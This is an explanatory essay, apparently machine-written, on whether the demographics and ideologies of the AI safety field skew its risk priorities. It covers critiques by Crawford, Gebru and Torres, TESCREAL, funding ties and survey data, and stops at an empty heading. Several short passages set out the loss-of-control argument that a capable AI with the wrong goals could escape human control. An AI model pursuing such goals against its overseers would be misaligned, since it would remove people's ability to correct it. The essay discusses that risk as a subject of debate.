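# Does the makeup of the AI safety field distort which AI risks it takes seriously?

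## What the critics claim and what would have to be true

AI safety is research and policy work on preventing severe harm from highly capable AI. Such harm includes misuse by people, loss of human control over AI systems and, in the most extreme case, human extinction. AI ethics is research and advocacy on harms that AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitative labour. Some researchers work in both fields, but the two developed in different places and their leading figures have often disagreed. One of their disputes is over whether the people who work in AI safety are too alike to judge which dangers matter.

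Many AI safety ideas first took shape in the rationalist community, a network around the forum LessWrong and related blogs. Its best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, was arguing in the 2000s that a machine smarter than people could escape their control. Much of the field's early money came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. EA first focused on global poverty, and Globaia, a website critical of the movement, traces its later turn to longtermism to the arithmetic that if most people who will ever exist live in the far future, the most good seems to lie there too. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, or the most important one. Longtermists give special weight to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. But people don't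 have to be longtermists to work on AI safety, because a catastrophe within a few decades would kill people alive today.

Critics claim that the demographics of the AI safety field skew which risks it treats as serious. They describe the field as mostly white, male, wealthy and close to Silicon Valley. Several of the texts people cite for this critique are about the AI industry at large and barely discuss AI safety, so it helps to separate them from those about the field itself.

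### The critique in its main forms

Kate Crawford, a scholar of technology and society, gave the critique its best-known early form in *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* (2016), an essay for the New York Times. Crawford began with warnings from Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that outstrip human intelligence, and called this worry a distraction from the sexism and racism already present in working algorithms. In a passage that Boing Boing reprinted, Crawford observed that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men" and suggested that perhaps their greatest threat was a machine that became the new "apex predator", while people who already faced bias had more immediate threats. The essay is directly about the people who worry about advanced AI, but its claim about their motives is a guess, and Crawford gave no survey or count to support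 it.

The same year, Crawford and Calo (2016) argued in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in Nature, that fears about the future were drawing researchers away from the real risks of deployed systems. This charge doesn't depend on the demographic one, because a fear could crowd out other work no matter who held it.

West, Whittaker and Crawford (2019), in *Discriminating Systems*, extended the criticism to the whole AI industry. Writing for the AI Now Institute, a New York research centre on the social effects of AI, they compiled the figures they could find. Women were 18% of authors at leading AI conferences, 15% of AI research staff at Facebook and 10% at Google. Black workers were 2.5% of Google's workforce and 4% of Facebook's and Microsoft's. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru had counted six Black people among 8,500 attendees at the 2016 meeting of NeurIPS, the leading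 machine learning conference. West and colleagues argue that a skewed workforce and biased products are two versions of one problem, and that each reinforces the other. Their main example is a hiring tool that Amazon built from its past hiring records. The tool marked down résumés containing the word "women's". Amazon's engineers could not be sure of removing the bias, and the company abandoned the tool.

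The Amazon case is good evidence that past discrimination enters a system through its data, but weaker evidence that it mattered who the engineers were. A mixed team working from the same records would have built much the same tool, though it might have checked for bias sooner. The figures cover technology workers, professors and conference authors, with no separate count for AI safety.

Gebru took aim at AI safety by name. Google had ousted her in 2020, after she studied the harms of large language models. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, an essay for WIRED, described EA as "an overwhelmingly white male group" centred on Oxford and Silicon Valley. According to Gebru, its ideology now drives the research agenda in AI and has set off a race to spread harmful systems, in the name of safety. This goes a good deal further than Crawford, who had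 accused the worriers of looking away from present harm. Gebru accuses them of causing it. (She and the philosopher Émile Torres later traced the ideology to a bundle of movements they call TESCREAL.)

As an alternative, Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 for research that starts from the communities AI affects and stays independent of the large technology companies. In her book *The View from Somewhere*, described in Scientific American's *Stories by Timnit Gebru* as a memoir and manifesto, she argues for technology that serves more than industry and government. The title implies that every researcher looks at AI from a particular position.

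In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane applies that thought to Africa, comparing Western technology companies with colonial powers. Birhane argues that companies now take control through infrastructure, data and ready-made "solutions", as states once did by force. When Facebook announced in 2016 that it would map the population of most of the continent, Birhane argues, it appointed itself the authority on what counts as knowledge about Africans. The most concrete example is mammography, which detects breast cancer well in rich countries. In sub-Saharan Africa, patients are younger, arrive with advanced disease and have few treatments available, and research that Birhane cites found that self-examination and clinical examination serve women there better. A designer who knew only rich countries could export the wrong tool in good faith. Birhane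 does not reject AI as such and praises a locally built model that diagnoses disease in cassava plants. The argument concerns companies and their business model, and does not depend on the existence of the AI safety field.

Decolonial AI, scholarship that studies AI through the power relations left by colonialism, addresses safety briefly. In *Decolonial AI*, Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) criticise the Asilomar principles, guidelines that AI researchers drew up in 2017, for focusing on autonomous weapons and the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. They call both "critical issues", but say the drafters did not recognise that conflict zones in developing countries feel the risks to peace and security first, and did not ask whose values the principles represented. Technical safety research tries to make an AI system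 do what people intend, and they ask who gets to state that intention. They want researchers to study social safety together with technical safety. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory. Their proposal would broaden AI safety, whereas Gebru's essay treats the field's dominant form as a danger.

Mohamed and colleagues also cite a review which found that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little part in writing AI ethics guidelines. Geographic narrowness is therefore a problem for AI ethics too, and a critic who raises it only against AI safety is applying the test selectively.

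### The values study

Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) made the most careful measurement in this literature in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. They took the 100 most cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They reasoned that highly cited papers both reflect what a field admires and shape what it does next. Six researchers read the abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion of each paper and annotated more than 3,500 sentences.

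For each paper, they recorded how the authors justified the project, whether they discussed possible harm, and which companies or universities had employed or funded them. They also marked each sentence for the values it promoted, meaning the properties it presented as desirable in research. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights from earlier literature, tried the scheme on ten papers, and added new values as they found them. Pairs of annotators double-coded 40% of the papers. They agreed 87% of the time on individual values, but agreement was only moderate after correcting for chance (0.45, where 1 is perfect). Agreement was better on the categories for social need and harm.

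| What the papers contained | Share of the 100 papers |
| --- | --- |
| No mention of a social need | 68% |
| A social need, with no argument linking the work to it | 17% |
| A social need, with some argument | 11% |
| A social need, with a rigorous argument | 4% |
| No mention of possible harm | 98% |

Only two papers mentioned harm. One discussed it, and the other just noted the possibility. Performance was the most common value, appearing in 96% of papers, followed by generalization at 89%. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Over the decade, the share of papers with at least one corporate author rose from 24% to 55%, and the share with any corporate tie, including funding, rose from 45% to 79%.

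These numbers describe machine learning as a whole. Birhane and colleagues did not sample AI safety, and their headline result is unlikely to apply to it, since a field devoted to preventing catastrophe mentions harm routinely. A study of AI safety would need to examine which harms its papers mention and which they leave out. The team also did not record the race, sex or nationality of the researchers whose papers it studied, so the results cannot show that different people would have written different papers. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) later tried to detect research values by machine, but it left any link between those values and funding or author seniority to future work.

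*Ethical Considerations and Statistical Analysis of Industry Involvement in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that NeurIPS has required authors to describe the broader impact of their work since 2020. The sample stops in 2019, so the 98% figure predates that requirement. This helps the critics in one respect, because it shows that a large research community left out a whole class of question for years without feeling any need to explain why. It also suggests that new rules can get the same researchers to address those questions.

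### Four steps that can come apart

To get from "AI safety is mostly white men" to "AI safety gets the risks wrong", a critic needs four claims:

1. The field is narrow.
2. Background affects which dangers people notice.
3. This shifts the field's agenda.
4. Other harms lose attention as a result.

Testing the first claim requires comparing AI safety with machine learning as a whole. If the two have the same makeup, the complaint is about computing in general, and AI safety has inherited the problem. The result also depends on which traits are counted, because a group could be mixed by sex and nationality and still consist of people who attended the same few universities and read the same blogs.

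Critics usually explain the second claim by exposure to harm. Someone whom a face recognition system has failed to detect, or whose neighbourhood the police watch with predictive software, knows from experience that AI can do damage. West and colleagues note that, as white women, they do not experience discrimination as people of colour do. The idea is plausible, but a lopsided field is poor evidence for it because of selection effects. If an organisation recruits people who worry about extinction, its staff will share that worry whatever their backgrounds. A proper test would compare people of different backgrounds who had not already sorted themselves by which risks they fear.

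Individual differences might also cancel out before they affect a research agenda, so the third claim needs a separate mechanism. Critics point to social networks and funders. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, a discussion in which Gebru took part, one speaker notes that Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute shared office space for years with the Centre for Effective Altruism. Globaia adds that EA's career-advice arm lists AI safety research and AI governance as its top causes. When the same network advises students, hires them and funds their projects, its assumptions can spread widely without being challenged. However, funders do not always behave as the critics would expect. Pratyusha Kalluri, joint first author of the values study, was supported by a fellowship from Open Philanthropy, the largest grant-maker close to EA.

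A harder problem with the third claim is that the field's makeup can influence its agenda without distorting it. Suppose a background in computer science makes people quicker to worry about loss of control. That would be a distortion if the danger is remote, but useful early warning if it is real. Headcounts cannot settle which it is, so anyone who says the agenda is skewed is relying on some view of how large the various risks are, and needs to argue for that view.

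The fourth claim assumes that attention to one danger takes attention away from another. This may be true, since ministers have limited time and newspapers have limited space on their front pages. But alarm about one kind of AI harm might also bring money and political interest to the others, in which case the first three claims could all be true without AI ethics losing anything. Conversely, talk of extinction could crowd out work on discrimination even if the people talking about it were perfectly representative of humanity.

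### Does it matter where a belief comes from?

The safety side usually replies that the critique commits the genetic fallacy, judging a claim false because of where it came from or who holds it. The argument for loss of control says, roughly, that developers may build systems more capable than people, that they do not know how to give such systems reliably safe goals, and that a capable system with the wrong goals would be hard to stop. Each premise is true or false regardless of the race or income of the person who states it, so a critic who wants to reject the conclusion has to find the faulty premise.

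Yudkowsky discussed the genetic fallacy in a 2008 essay, years before this dispute, and treated it more carefully than people usually do in arguments. He accepted that attacking a belief through its origins is formally a mistake, because what first caused a belief is different from the support it has now. But he also thought such attacks have real force among humans, who change their minds less often than they suppose. Someone who learns that many of their ideas came from an unreliable source should be suspicious if they review those ideas and conclude that every one was right.

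That leaves two uses for facts about how people came to hold a belief. One is to judge how much weight their agreement deserves. Most people cannot check the technical case for existential risk and have to rely partly on how many informed people accept it. Fifty researchers who reached a view separately are much better evidence for it than fifty who learned it from one another, so it is reasonable to ask how independently the believers reached their view.

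The other use concerns questions that nobody asked. Mohamed and colleagues point to a strong consensus among philosophers of science that moral and social values have a legitimate role in choosing research projects. If so, a field's choice of topics will reflect its members' concerns even when their reasoning on each topic is flawless, and checking the published arguments one by one will never reveal which topics are missing. Birhane saw a small example as a doctoral student. According to the Mozilla Foundation's *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, the people around her were absorbed in building models and no one was asking what the datasets contained, an omission that didn't require any of them to believe anything false.

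A public exchange in May 2023 shows both the weak and the strong use of origins. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped to found modern AI, left Google to speak about its dangers. He told CNN that he was "just a scientist who suddenly realized that these things are getting smarter than us", as Korn reported. Asked about Gebru and other researchers who had raised alarms earlier, Hinton replied that their concerns were less existentially serious than the prospect of machines outsmarting people and taking over. He has also said that bias and discrimination are happening now and need urgent attention, so he ranked them lower without dismissing them.

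Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation and a co-author of *Discriminating Systems*, answered Hinton in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She called his interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" and said he had not shown up when Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, were taking real risks. Whittaker was astonished that anyone could say that present harms, which fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and workers in insecure jobs, were not existential. She took this to mean that they were not existential to Hinton. Mitchell made a similar complaint in a story that Courthouse News carried, calling it "a privilege" to be able to jump past present harms.

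Whittaker's criticism does not rebut Hinton's argument. His silence at Google, if it was a failing, has no bearing on whether AI could take control, and extinction would also kill the people Whittaker is speaking for. His ranking of the risks depends on how likely the catastrophe is, and his comfort doesn't affect that likelihood. His demographics also don't easily explain why his view changed when it did. He was a prosperous white man in both 2020 and 2023, and by his own account what changed was his estimate of the machines.

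But Whittaker also asked who has power over these systems in the meantime, which Hinton's comparison passed over. Ranking risks by severity treats AI as a single actor that either stays under human control or escapes it, whereas Whittaker is concerned with the corporations that already control it. A few weeks later she told Context that meaningful regulation would come from demands by "the people who are most at risk of harm", and warned that the industry had too much influence over the rules then being prepared. Someone who agrees with Hinton about extinction can still want an answer to her question, and a person who has organised workers against a technology company, as Whittaker did at Google, is more likely to ask that sort of question.

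## The argument from ideology: TESCREAL and its critics

Whittaker asked who controls AI, and Gebru and Torres ask what those people believe and why they want to build AGI. Their paper, *The TESCREAL Bundle*, came out in April 2024 in *Ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power*, a special issue of the online journal First Monday. They argue that the race to AGI is driven by seven overlapping ideologies that all go back to eugenics, the project of "improving" humanity by controlling who has children. This is a grave charge, since governments forcibly sterilised people in the name of eugenics, including in California until 1979. Torres, once a longtermist philosopher, now considers the bundle dangerous.

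TESCREAL is an acronym of the seven names. The table is based on Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race*, a sympathetic explanation of the paper.

| Ideology | Central belief | Link to eugenics that Gebru and Torres draw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transhumanism | People should use technology to become smarter, healthier and very long-lived "posthumans" | Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, became president of the British Eugenics Society in 1959 |
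| Extropianism | Intelligence and order should grow without limit, through technology and free markets | Leading members ranked races by intelligence on a mailing list in 1996 |
| Singularitarianism | Self-improving AI will bring a break in human history | Bostrom in 2002 listed "dysgenic pressures", less intelligent people having more children, as an existential risk |
| Cosmism (modern) | Posthumans and uploaded minds should spread through the universe | Ben Goertzel, author of its manifesto, wanted "transhuman AGI" |
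| Rationalism | People can train themselves to reason better, and AI is where this matters most | Preoccupation with IQ, and approving citations of Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve* |
| Effective altruism | Evidence and calculation can show how to do the most good | The Centre for Effective Altruism tested a score for people based partly on IQ |
| Longtermism | Effects on the far future are a key moral priority, or the most important one | Bostrom's remark that a "giant massacre for man" could be a small misstep for mankind |

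Only the Huxley entry describes a line of descent from the eugenics movement itself. Most of the others concern things that members said or did decades later, and the longtermism entry isn't about heredity at all. The paper makes several claims that need different evidence. Historians can assess the claim of descent. Showing that discriminatory attitudes are common today would require a survey of members or something equivalent. Showing that ideology determines what companies build would require comparing what they built with what they would have built for profit alone.

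### Descent from eugenics

Transhumanism has historical links to both eugenics and AI safety. Huxley wrote that humanity could transcend itself by controlling "the mechanisms of heredity". Globaia records that Bostrom and Yudkowsky were both active in the 1990s among the Extropians, the first organised transhumanists. Both later shaped how people think about AI risk. Gebru and Torres call modern transhumanism a second wave of eugenics, in which individuals choose the improvements that states once imposed.

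Whether that label is fair depends on what made eugenics wrong. If it was coercion, a couple who freely select an embryo are doing something quite different. If it was the ranking of people by inherited worth, free choice removes only part of the problem. The paper's readers will disagree about this, and archival research won't settle it.

James Hughes, a sociologist, and Eli Sennesh attacked the bundle idea in a 2023 essay, before the paper came out. They shared some of the criticism of Silicon Valley's elite, but argued that the critics had left out the progressive wing of each philosophy. Hughes has a stake in this because he used to run the World Transhumanist Association, but he and Sennesh are right that a history of these philosophies that includes only their worst predecessors is a poor guide to them. They were less fair in calling the TESCREAL account a conspiracy theory, because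 the people it describes plainly share friends, funders and ideas, which doesn't require a secret plan.

The origin of AGI as a goal is less clear. Goertzel co-edited the first book on AGI, published in 2007. According to Vrye Weekblad (2024), one contribution quoted the psychologist Linda Gottfredson, who held that general intelligence is a real and highly heritable trait and later wrote about IQ differences between racial groups. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell offers a more ordinary history in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*. She says researchers used the term to recall the field's original aim because they were frustrated that it had narrowed to single tasks, such as the chess that IBM's Deep Blue played. The 1955 proposal for the workshop that launched AI, written two years before Huxley's essay, described machines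 capable of the most advanced human thought.

*TESCREAL*, a later encyclopedia entry by Torres, also traces the movement to nineteenth-century Russian Cosmism, which makes eugenics look less like its only source. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, an essay on the EA Forum, in turn traces Gebru and Torres's own talk of techno-millenarianism to twentieth-century theological disputes. That origin is little help in judging whether Gebru and Torres are right, just as Huxley's presidency is little help in judging whether AI is dangerous.

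### Who belongs in the bundle

The TESCREAL bundle includes people with opposite views on AI development. Yudkowsky wants to stop AI research indefinitely because he expects AGI to kill everyone. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile, thinks delaying AI will cause deaths.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the fullest reply from a writer sympathetic to EA, Brennan concedes that the two men share a good deal. Both assume that human minds aren't special, that the future will get strange quickly and that our descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look much the same to a medieval peasant because both accept voting and free speech. On this view, the acronym helps outsiders follow a conversation whose premises the participants rarely state, but it is a mistake to treat every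 participant as a believer in the whole list, since plenty of effective altruists worry about AI and reject transhumanism.

Torres had already answered the first part of this objection in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, arguing that "doomers" and "accelerationists" disagree only about the odds. Both see advanced technology as the way to a posthuman utopia, and the doomers fear AGI largely because it could destroy that utopia. This is a fair description of some people, including Yudkowsky, who has spoken of nuclear survivors still having a chance of reaching the stars. It explains much less about which policies people support. Torres also favours a moratorium on AI research, as Brennan points out, so Yudkowsky is closer on policy to Torres than to Andreessen.

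The definition of a TESCREAList also shifts. Early in the Truthdig article, it means someone who endorses most or all of the bundle. Later it means anyone "linked to more than one" of the ideologies, which could include a student who donates to malaria charities through EA and reads LessWrong. In May 2023, Gebru applied the label loosely to Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. People of Color in Tech (2023) quoted her as saying that he had "decided to FULLY align himself" with the bundle by writing about rogue AI and citing people like Bostrom. But citing Bostrom on one question doesn't make someone a transhumanist. If worrying about rogue AI is enough to make someone a TESCREAList, then the claim that TESCREAL ideology produces the worry becomes true by definition.

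Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views and may not know of them. According to Jaiswal's summary in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), they claim that the ideologies still drive the race through the people who set goals and provide money. This works as an answer about employees at AI companies, but it doesn't address researchers such as Bengio and Hinton, who became worried late in their careers and gave technical reasons.

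Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about how likely AI is to drive humanity extinct in the next few decades, and has little to do with longtermism. That seems right but incomplete. Brennan writes mostly about Torres's journalism, says almost nothing about eugenics or race, and spends many paragraphs on Torres's apparent hostility to economic growth, which has no bearing on whether the TESCREAL bundle exists. Brennan also concedes to the demographic critique that the discussion should include more people "who didn't obsessively read science fiction novels when they were 16".

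### What the controversies show about attitudes

In a passage reproduced on DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Gebru and Torres write that racism, classism, ableism and other attitudes of the old eugenicists "remain widespread" in the movement to build AGI. Their evidence comes from the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting and histories of eugenics. Leaders' views matter because leaders influence who gets hired and what people feel free to say, but quotations from them cannot show how many members agree.

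Some of the quotations also need context. Bostrom did list dysgenic pressures as a risk in 2002, but he added that measured IQ had been rising and that genetic engineering would probably overtake any such trend. The scoring scheme at the Centre for Effective Altruism is better evidence, because it concerns something an organisation did. Carla Cremer, a former effective altruist, revealed that it awarded points only for an IQ above 120 and gave low value to people who worked on poverty or climate change. The centre tested this scheme, which is not the same as choosing staff with it, but someone there thought it worth testing.

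The best-known controversy concerns an email Bostrom sent to the Extropian mailing list as a student in the mid-1990s. He wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. Torres found the email, and in January 2023 Bostrom published it himself with an apology. He repudiated it as disgusting but declined to say whether genes contribute to differences between groups, saying the question was outside his expertise. Torres takes this as a refusal to withdraw the claim about intelligence. The Centre for Effective Altruism condemned his words. Bostrom later reported that Oxford had investigated and told him it did not consider him a racist.

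The email is good evidence of what one man, later very influential, believed in the 1990s, and the apology is weaker evidence of what he believed in 2023. Neither is strong evidence about AI safety researchers in general, many of whom were children when he wrote the email. He later complained on his website of "a swarm of bloodthirsty mosquitoes" distracting him from what was important, and this may be more relevant to the field's priorities. Torres sees in it the habit that the critics object to, of treating everything short of extinction as trivial.

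TIME's February 2023 report is about conduct in EA circles. Women told its reporter, Charlotte Alter, of harassment, coercion and assault, and described a mostly male world in which colleagues, funders, housemates and sexual partners were often the same people. A man a woman complained about might have influence over her next job. The Centre for Effective Altruism said it had already barred some of the accused from its events. One prominent figure then identified himself as one of the men in the article and resigned from the board of the British charity that housed the centre.

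The article contains allegations, several of them anonymous, and it can't show whether harassment is more common in EA than in other young, male-dominated fields. It is relevant to who stays in the field, not to eugenics. When women leave after such treatment, the field loses their judgement and can end up narrower than its recruitment would suggest. This matters more to the demographic critique than Bostrom's email does, although critics cite the email more often.

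Manifest is a conference about prediction markets, which let people bet on future events. In June 2024 it was held at a Berkeley venue run by the team behind LessWrong. The Guardian reported that the speakers included several people known for promoting genetic explanations of racial differences or for other far-right views. One was the writer Richard Hanania, who had written under a pseudonym for white-supremacist sites about a decade earlier and has since disavowed those articles. An attendee then wrote on the EA Forum that the event had been very uncomfortable. The organisers defended inviting people with interesting views on forecasting, whatever else they believed. A long argument followed over whether such guests drive others away.

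Manifest wasn't an AI safety conference, and inviting a speaker is different from agreeing with him. But the dispute shows that some people near the field will tolerate racist views for the sake of open debate. That tolerance may also affect who attends, because the list of speakers gives Black researchers a reason to stay away that white researchers don't have, though nobody has counted how many did.

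### Money and the language of safety

Gebru and Torres make a stronger case when they trace the early funding of AGI companies. The billionaire Peter Thiel gave more than $1.6 million to Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, secured Thiel's investment after a 2010 summit on the Singularity, and Musk and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn also invested in DeepMind. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI executives, raised $704 million within a year, including $500 million from companies run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then EA's most famous donor and was later convicted of fraud.

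These sums strongly suggest that beliefs about superintelligence had at least some influence on which laboratories exist. However, some of the ties are weaker than they look. Globaia's funding chart labels a $5.16 million Open Philanthropy grant as going to Musk's company xAI, but it went to the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit whose director advises xAI.

Ideology explains the later growth of these companies less well. Microsoft's reported investment of $10 billion in OpenAI in 2023 was more than 300 times Open Philanthropy's grant, and Microsoft is not known for holding TESCREAL beliefs such as the need to colonise space. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* cites an agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. Torres accepts that Microsoft and Google want profit, but replies that the TESCREAL bundle is "no less integral". The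 two explanations probably fit different periods. An investor needed unusual beliefs to put money into AGI in 2010, but by 2023 an interest in revenue was enough.

EA's later influence is harder to measure, partly because people have become evasive about it. The EA Forum post *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA* collects examples. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, called effective altruism "a bit of an outdated term", although her husband, Holden Karnofsky, co-founded one of its main philanthropic organisations and joined Anthropic in 2025. Such ties show that people know one another and probably share assumptions, but not that they made any decision differently as a result.

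The charge most directly about AI safety is that its language helps companies escape accountability. Gebru and Torres argue that a company working towards AGI can present itself as humanity's protector while it centralises power and releases unsafe products. As examples of harm, they cite Kenyan workers who earned as little as $1.32 an hour labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI's filters, and a start-up that translates Ethiopian languages. The start-up's chief technology officer said investors abandoned it because they thought OpenAI and Meta had made it obsolete, though the large models performed poorly in those languages. Gebru and Torres also quote Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, who responded to a question about harms such as biometric surveillance by saying that once everyone is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter".

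Tegmark's answer is a clear case of someone using the risk of extinction to set another concern aside. The other cases show that companies did harm, but they leave open whether talk of extinction helped them get away with it. Showing that it did would require an example of a regulator or newspaper that dropped its scrutiny because of such talk.

Effective altruists have not always answered such charges well. One person who posted Gebru's WIRED essay on the EA Forum proposed a database of "misinformation" about EA but named no error in the essay. One commenter thought a database would waste everyone's time. Another argued that the best way to prove Gebru wrong was to work on the harms she described, and said they wouldn't miss large language models if companies withdrew them from public use. Another post, *How to engage with AI 4 Social Justice actors*, called the hostility regrettable and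 argued that Gebru and Mitchell deserved as much support as possible after Google's treatment of them.

### Systems for defined tasks

Gebru and Torres propose that people stop trying to build AGI and instead build tools for specified jobs. In the paper's abstract, they argue that engineers can evaluate a system with a particular application but cannot properly test an undefined one for safety. A tester can measure how often a program misses disease in a crop, but nobody can draw up the equivalent test for a machine that is supposed to do everything. In 2022 Meta advertised its Galactica model as able to summarise papers, solve mathematical problems "and more". It withdrew the public demo after three days because users had got it to produce authoritative-sounding nonsense, some of it about the benefits of eating crushed glass.

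This is the best argument in the paper, and it doesn't depend on the history of eugenics. Many AI safety researchers would accept much of it, since they too doubt that anyone can guarantee the behaviour of a very general system. They would add that testers can still check such a system for particular dangers, such as helping someone make a weapon, and that companies can limit where they deploy it.

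Systems with well-defined tasks can still cause harm. Face recognition, predictive policing and Amazon's hiring tool all had well-defined tasks, and many of the standard examples of harm in AI ethics come from them. The proposal also leaves open how to stop everyone else from building AGI. Brennan presses Torres on this, arguing that a moratorium would have to be backed by some threat of force. Anyone who wants to end the race to AGI faces that problem, whatever they think of transhumanism.

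### The journalists' version

Journalists took up the theme before the paper was out. Troy's *Understanding TESCREAL* used the bundle to explain a turn to the right in Silicon Valley. Politico's reporting was more substantial. In October 2023 it revealed that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which was paying the salaries of fellows who worked on AI in congressional offices, federal departments and think tanks. The reporting documented how an EA funder's money reached people who draft policy, and voters have good reason to want to know about it. Politico's sources also claimed that the fellows were steering Washington towards remote risks and towards licensing rules that would suit the leading laboratories, but they inferred this from who paid the fellows. Horizon denied directing its fellows' work, and testing the claim would require comparing what offices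 with and without fellows went on to do.

Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) draws on much more evidence. Hao interviewed around 260 people, more than 90 of them current or former OpenAI staff, and also reported from places the industry has harmed, including Kenya and Chile. She found that many people in the industry believe fervently in AGI, and her reporting makes it very hard to dismiss talk of AGI as mere marketing. All Global News' *Karen Hao on the Empire of AI, AGI & the Cost of Belief* relays her comparison of the industry with European empires, which justified conquest by promising Christian salvation. That comparison is an interpretation, and a reader can accept her account of the Kenyan workers without it.

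In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the science journalist Adam Becker, who trained as an astrophysicist, examines the technological promises one at a time. He is most convincing on space, where he can point to Martian radiation and toxic soil. He infers that hopes of space settlement, digital immortality and superintelligence belong to one creed of salvation through technology, which flatters billionaires and excuses them from dealing with problems on Earth. But even if Mars is never habitable, a machine more capable than people could still escape their control, so Becker needs a separate argument against superintelligence. He offers one, but AI's progress since the book appeared has made it harder to defend.

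## Who works in AI safety, and whether background predicts concern

Gebru and Torres describe the movement mostly through its famous members. Nobody keeps a register of people who work in AI safety, so figures on the field as a whole come from surveys of groups that overlap with it, some of which are much larger.

### Who is in the field

Effective altruists regularly survey their movement, and 2,078 people answered in 2024. Many of them have little to do with AI. About 35% called AI risk a top priority, and 30% said the same of global health and poverty. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed the field more directly in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, questioning about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists, are a rough substitute for the rationalist community.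 *ACX Survey Results 2025* records 5,975 respondents, and *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* compares them with the US population, though its author warns that AI wrote much of the analysis.

For comparison, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts in AI risks ranging from opaque systems to AI that pursues its own goals. In *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in general in the summer of 2024.

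| Group | Responses | Men | Other traits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effective altruists | 2,078 | 68.8% | 75% white |
| Astral Codex Ten readers | 5,975 | 87.8% | 86.8% white, 0.6% Black |
| Alignment researchers | about 125 | 84% | Most are under 30 |
| AI risk experts | 272 | 68.4% | 79% in North America or Europe, 0.9% in Africa |
| AI researchers at large | 4,260 | 81% | 17% in low- and middle-income countries |

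Berg and colleagues also report a ratio of nine men to one woman, which is consistent with the 84% figure if about 7% of respondents were neither men nor women, or did not say.

The share of men among alignment researchers is similar to that among AI researchers in general, and it is noticeably lower among the broader group of risk experts. Criticism of the number of men in AI safety therefore applies largely to computing as a whole. Critics have a stronger case on geography. Of the 211 risk experts who gave a region, two worked in Africa and three in Latin America or the Caribbean. AI research at large seems less geographically concentrated, even though O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed only people who had published in English.

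It is hard to tell whether AI ethics draws on a broader group of people than AI safety, because demographic counts of participants at FAccT, a leading AI ethics conference, are hard to find. The closest substitute, *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), surveyed 93 researchers from both fields, mostly recruited through a conference on safe and ethical AI. In that sample, 47.3% were in North America and 44.1% in Europe. Because the survey mixes the two fields, it can't show which is broader, but it gives no reason to think that adding ethicists makes the group more global.

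The largest gap in the evidence concerns race. Critics emphasize it, but the racial figures above describe a movement and a blog's readers rather than safety researchers specifically. Both samples are whiter than the General Social Survey's 2024 US sample, which was 70.3% white and 17.6% Black, but both also include people outside the United States.

The newest data on people entering the field come from MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people with AI safety mentors in each cohort. According to MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, women made up 24% of the applicants who gave their gender for the seventh cohort (126 of 517) and 31% for the tenth, in summer 2026 (430 of 1,373). In the winter of 2023–24, MATS had four men for every woman among its fellows and twelve for every woman among its mentors.

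Most of the gender imbalance at MATS was already there when people applied. Across the four cohorts combined, 8.2% of men's applications and 7.8% of women's met the mentors' standard, so that stage of selection added almost nothing to the imbalance. In a wider analysis of its admissions, MATS (2026) found that a reference from an AI safety organisation was a stronger signal of success than any other type of reference. Such referees may simply be better judges of the work, but a programme that treats men and women alike can still favour people whom the network already knows.

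In optional comments to Berg and colleagues, alignment researchers described their own community as small and insular, with a few thought leaders who had too much influence. Only four of the roughly 125 researchers called themselves conservative. Among effective altruists who named a university, about 30% had attended one ranked in the world's top 25. If the worry is that members of the field learned their views from one another, these facts matter at least as much as the number of men.

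### Why the counts are uncertain

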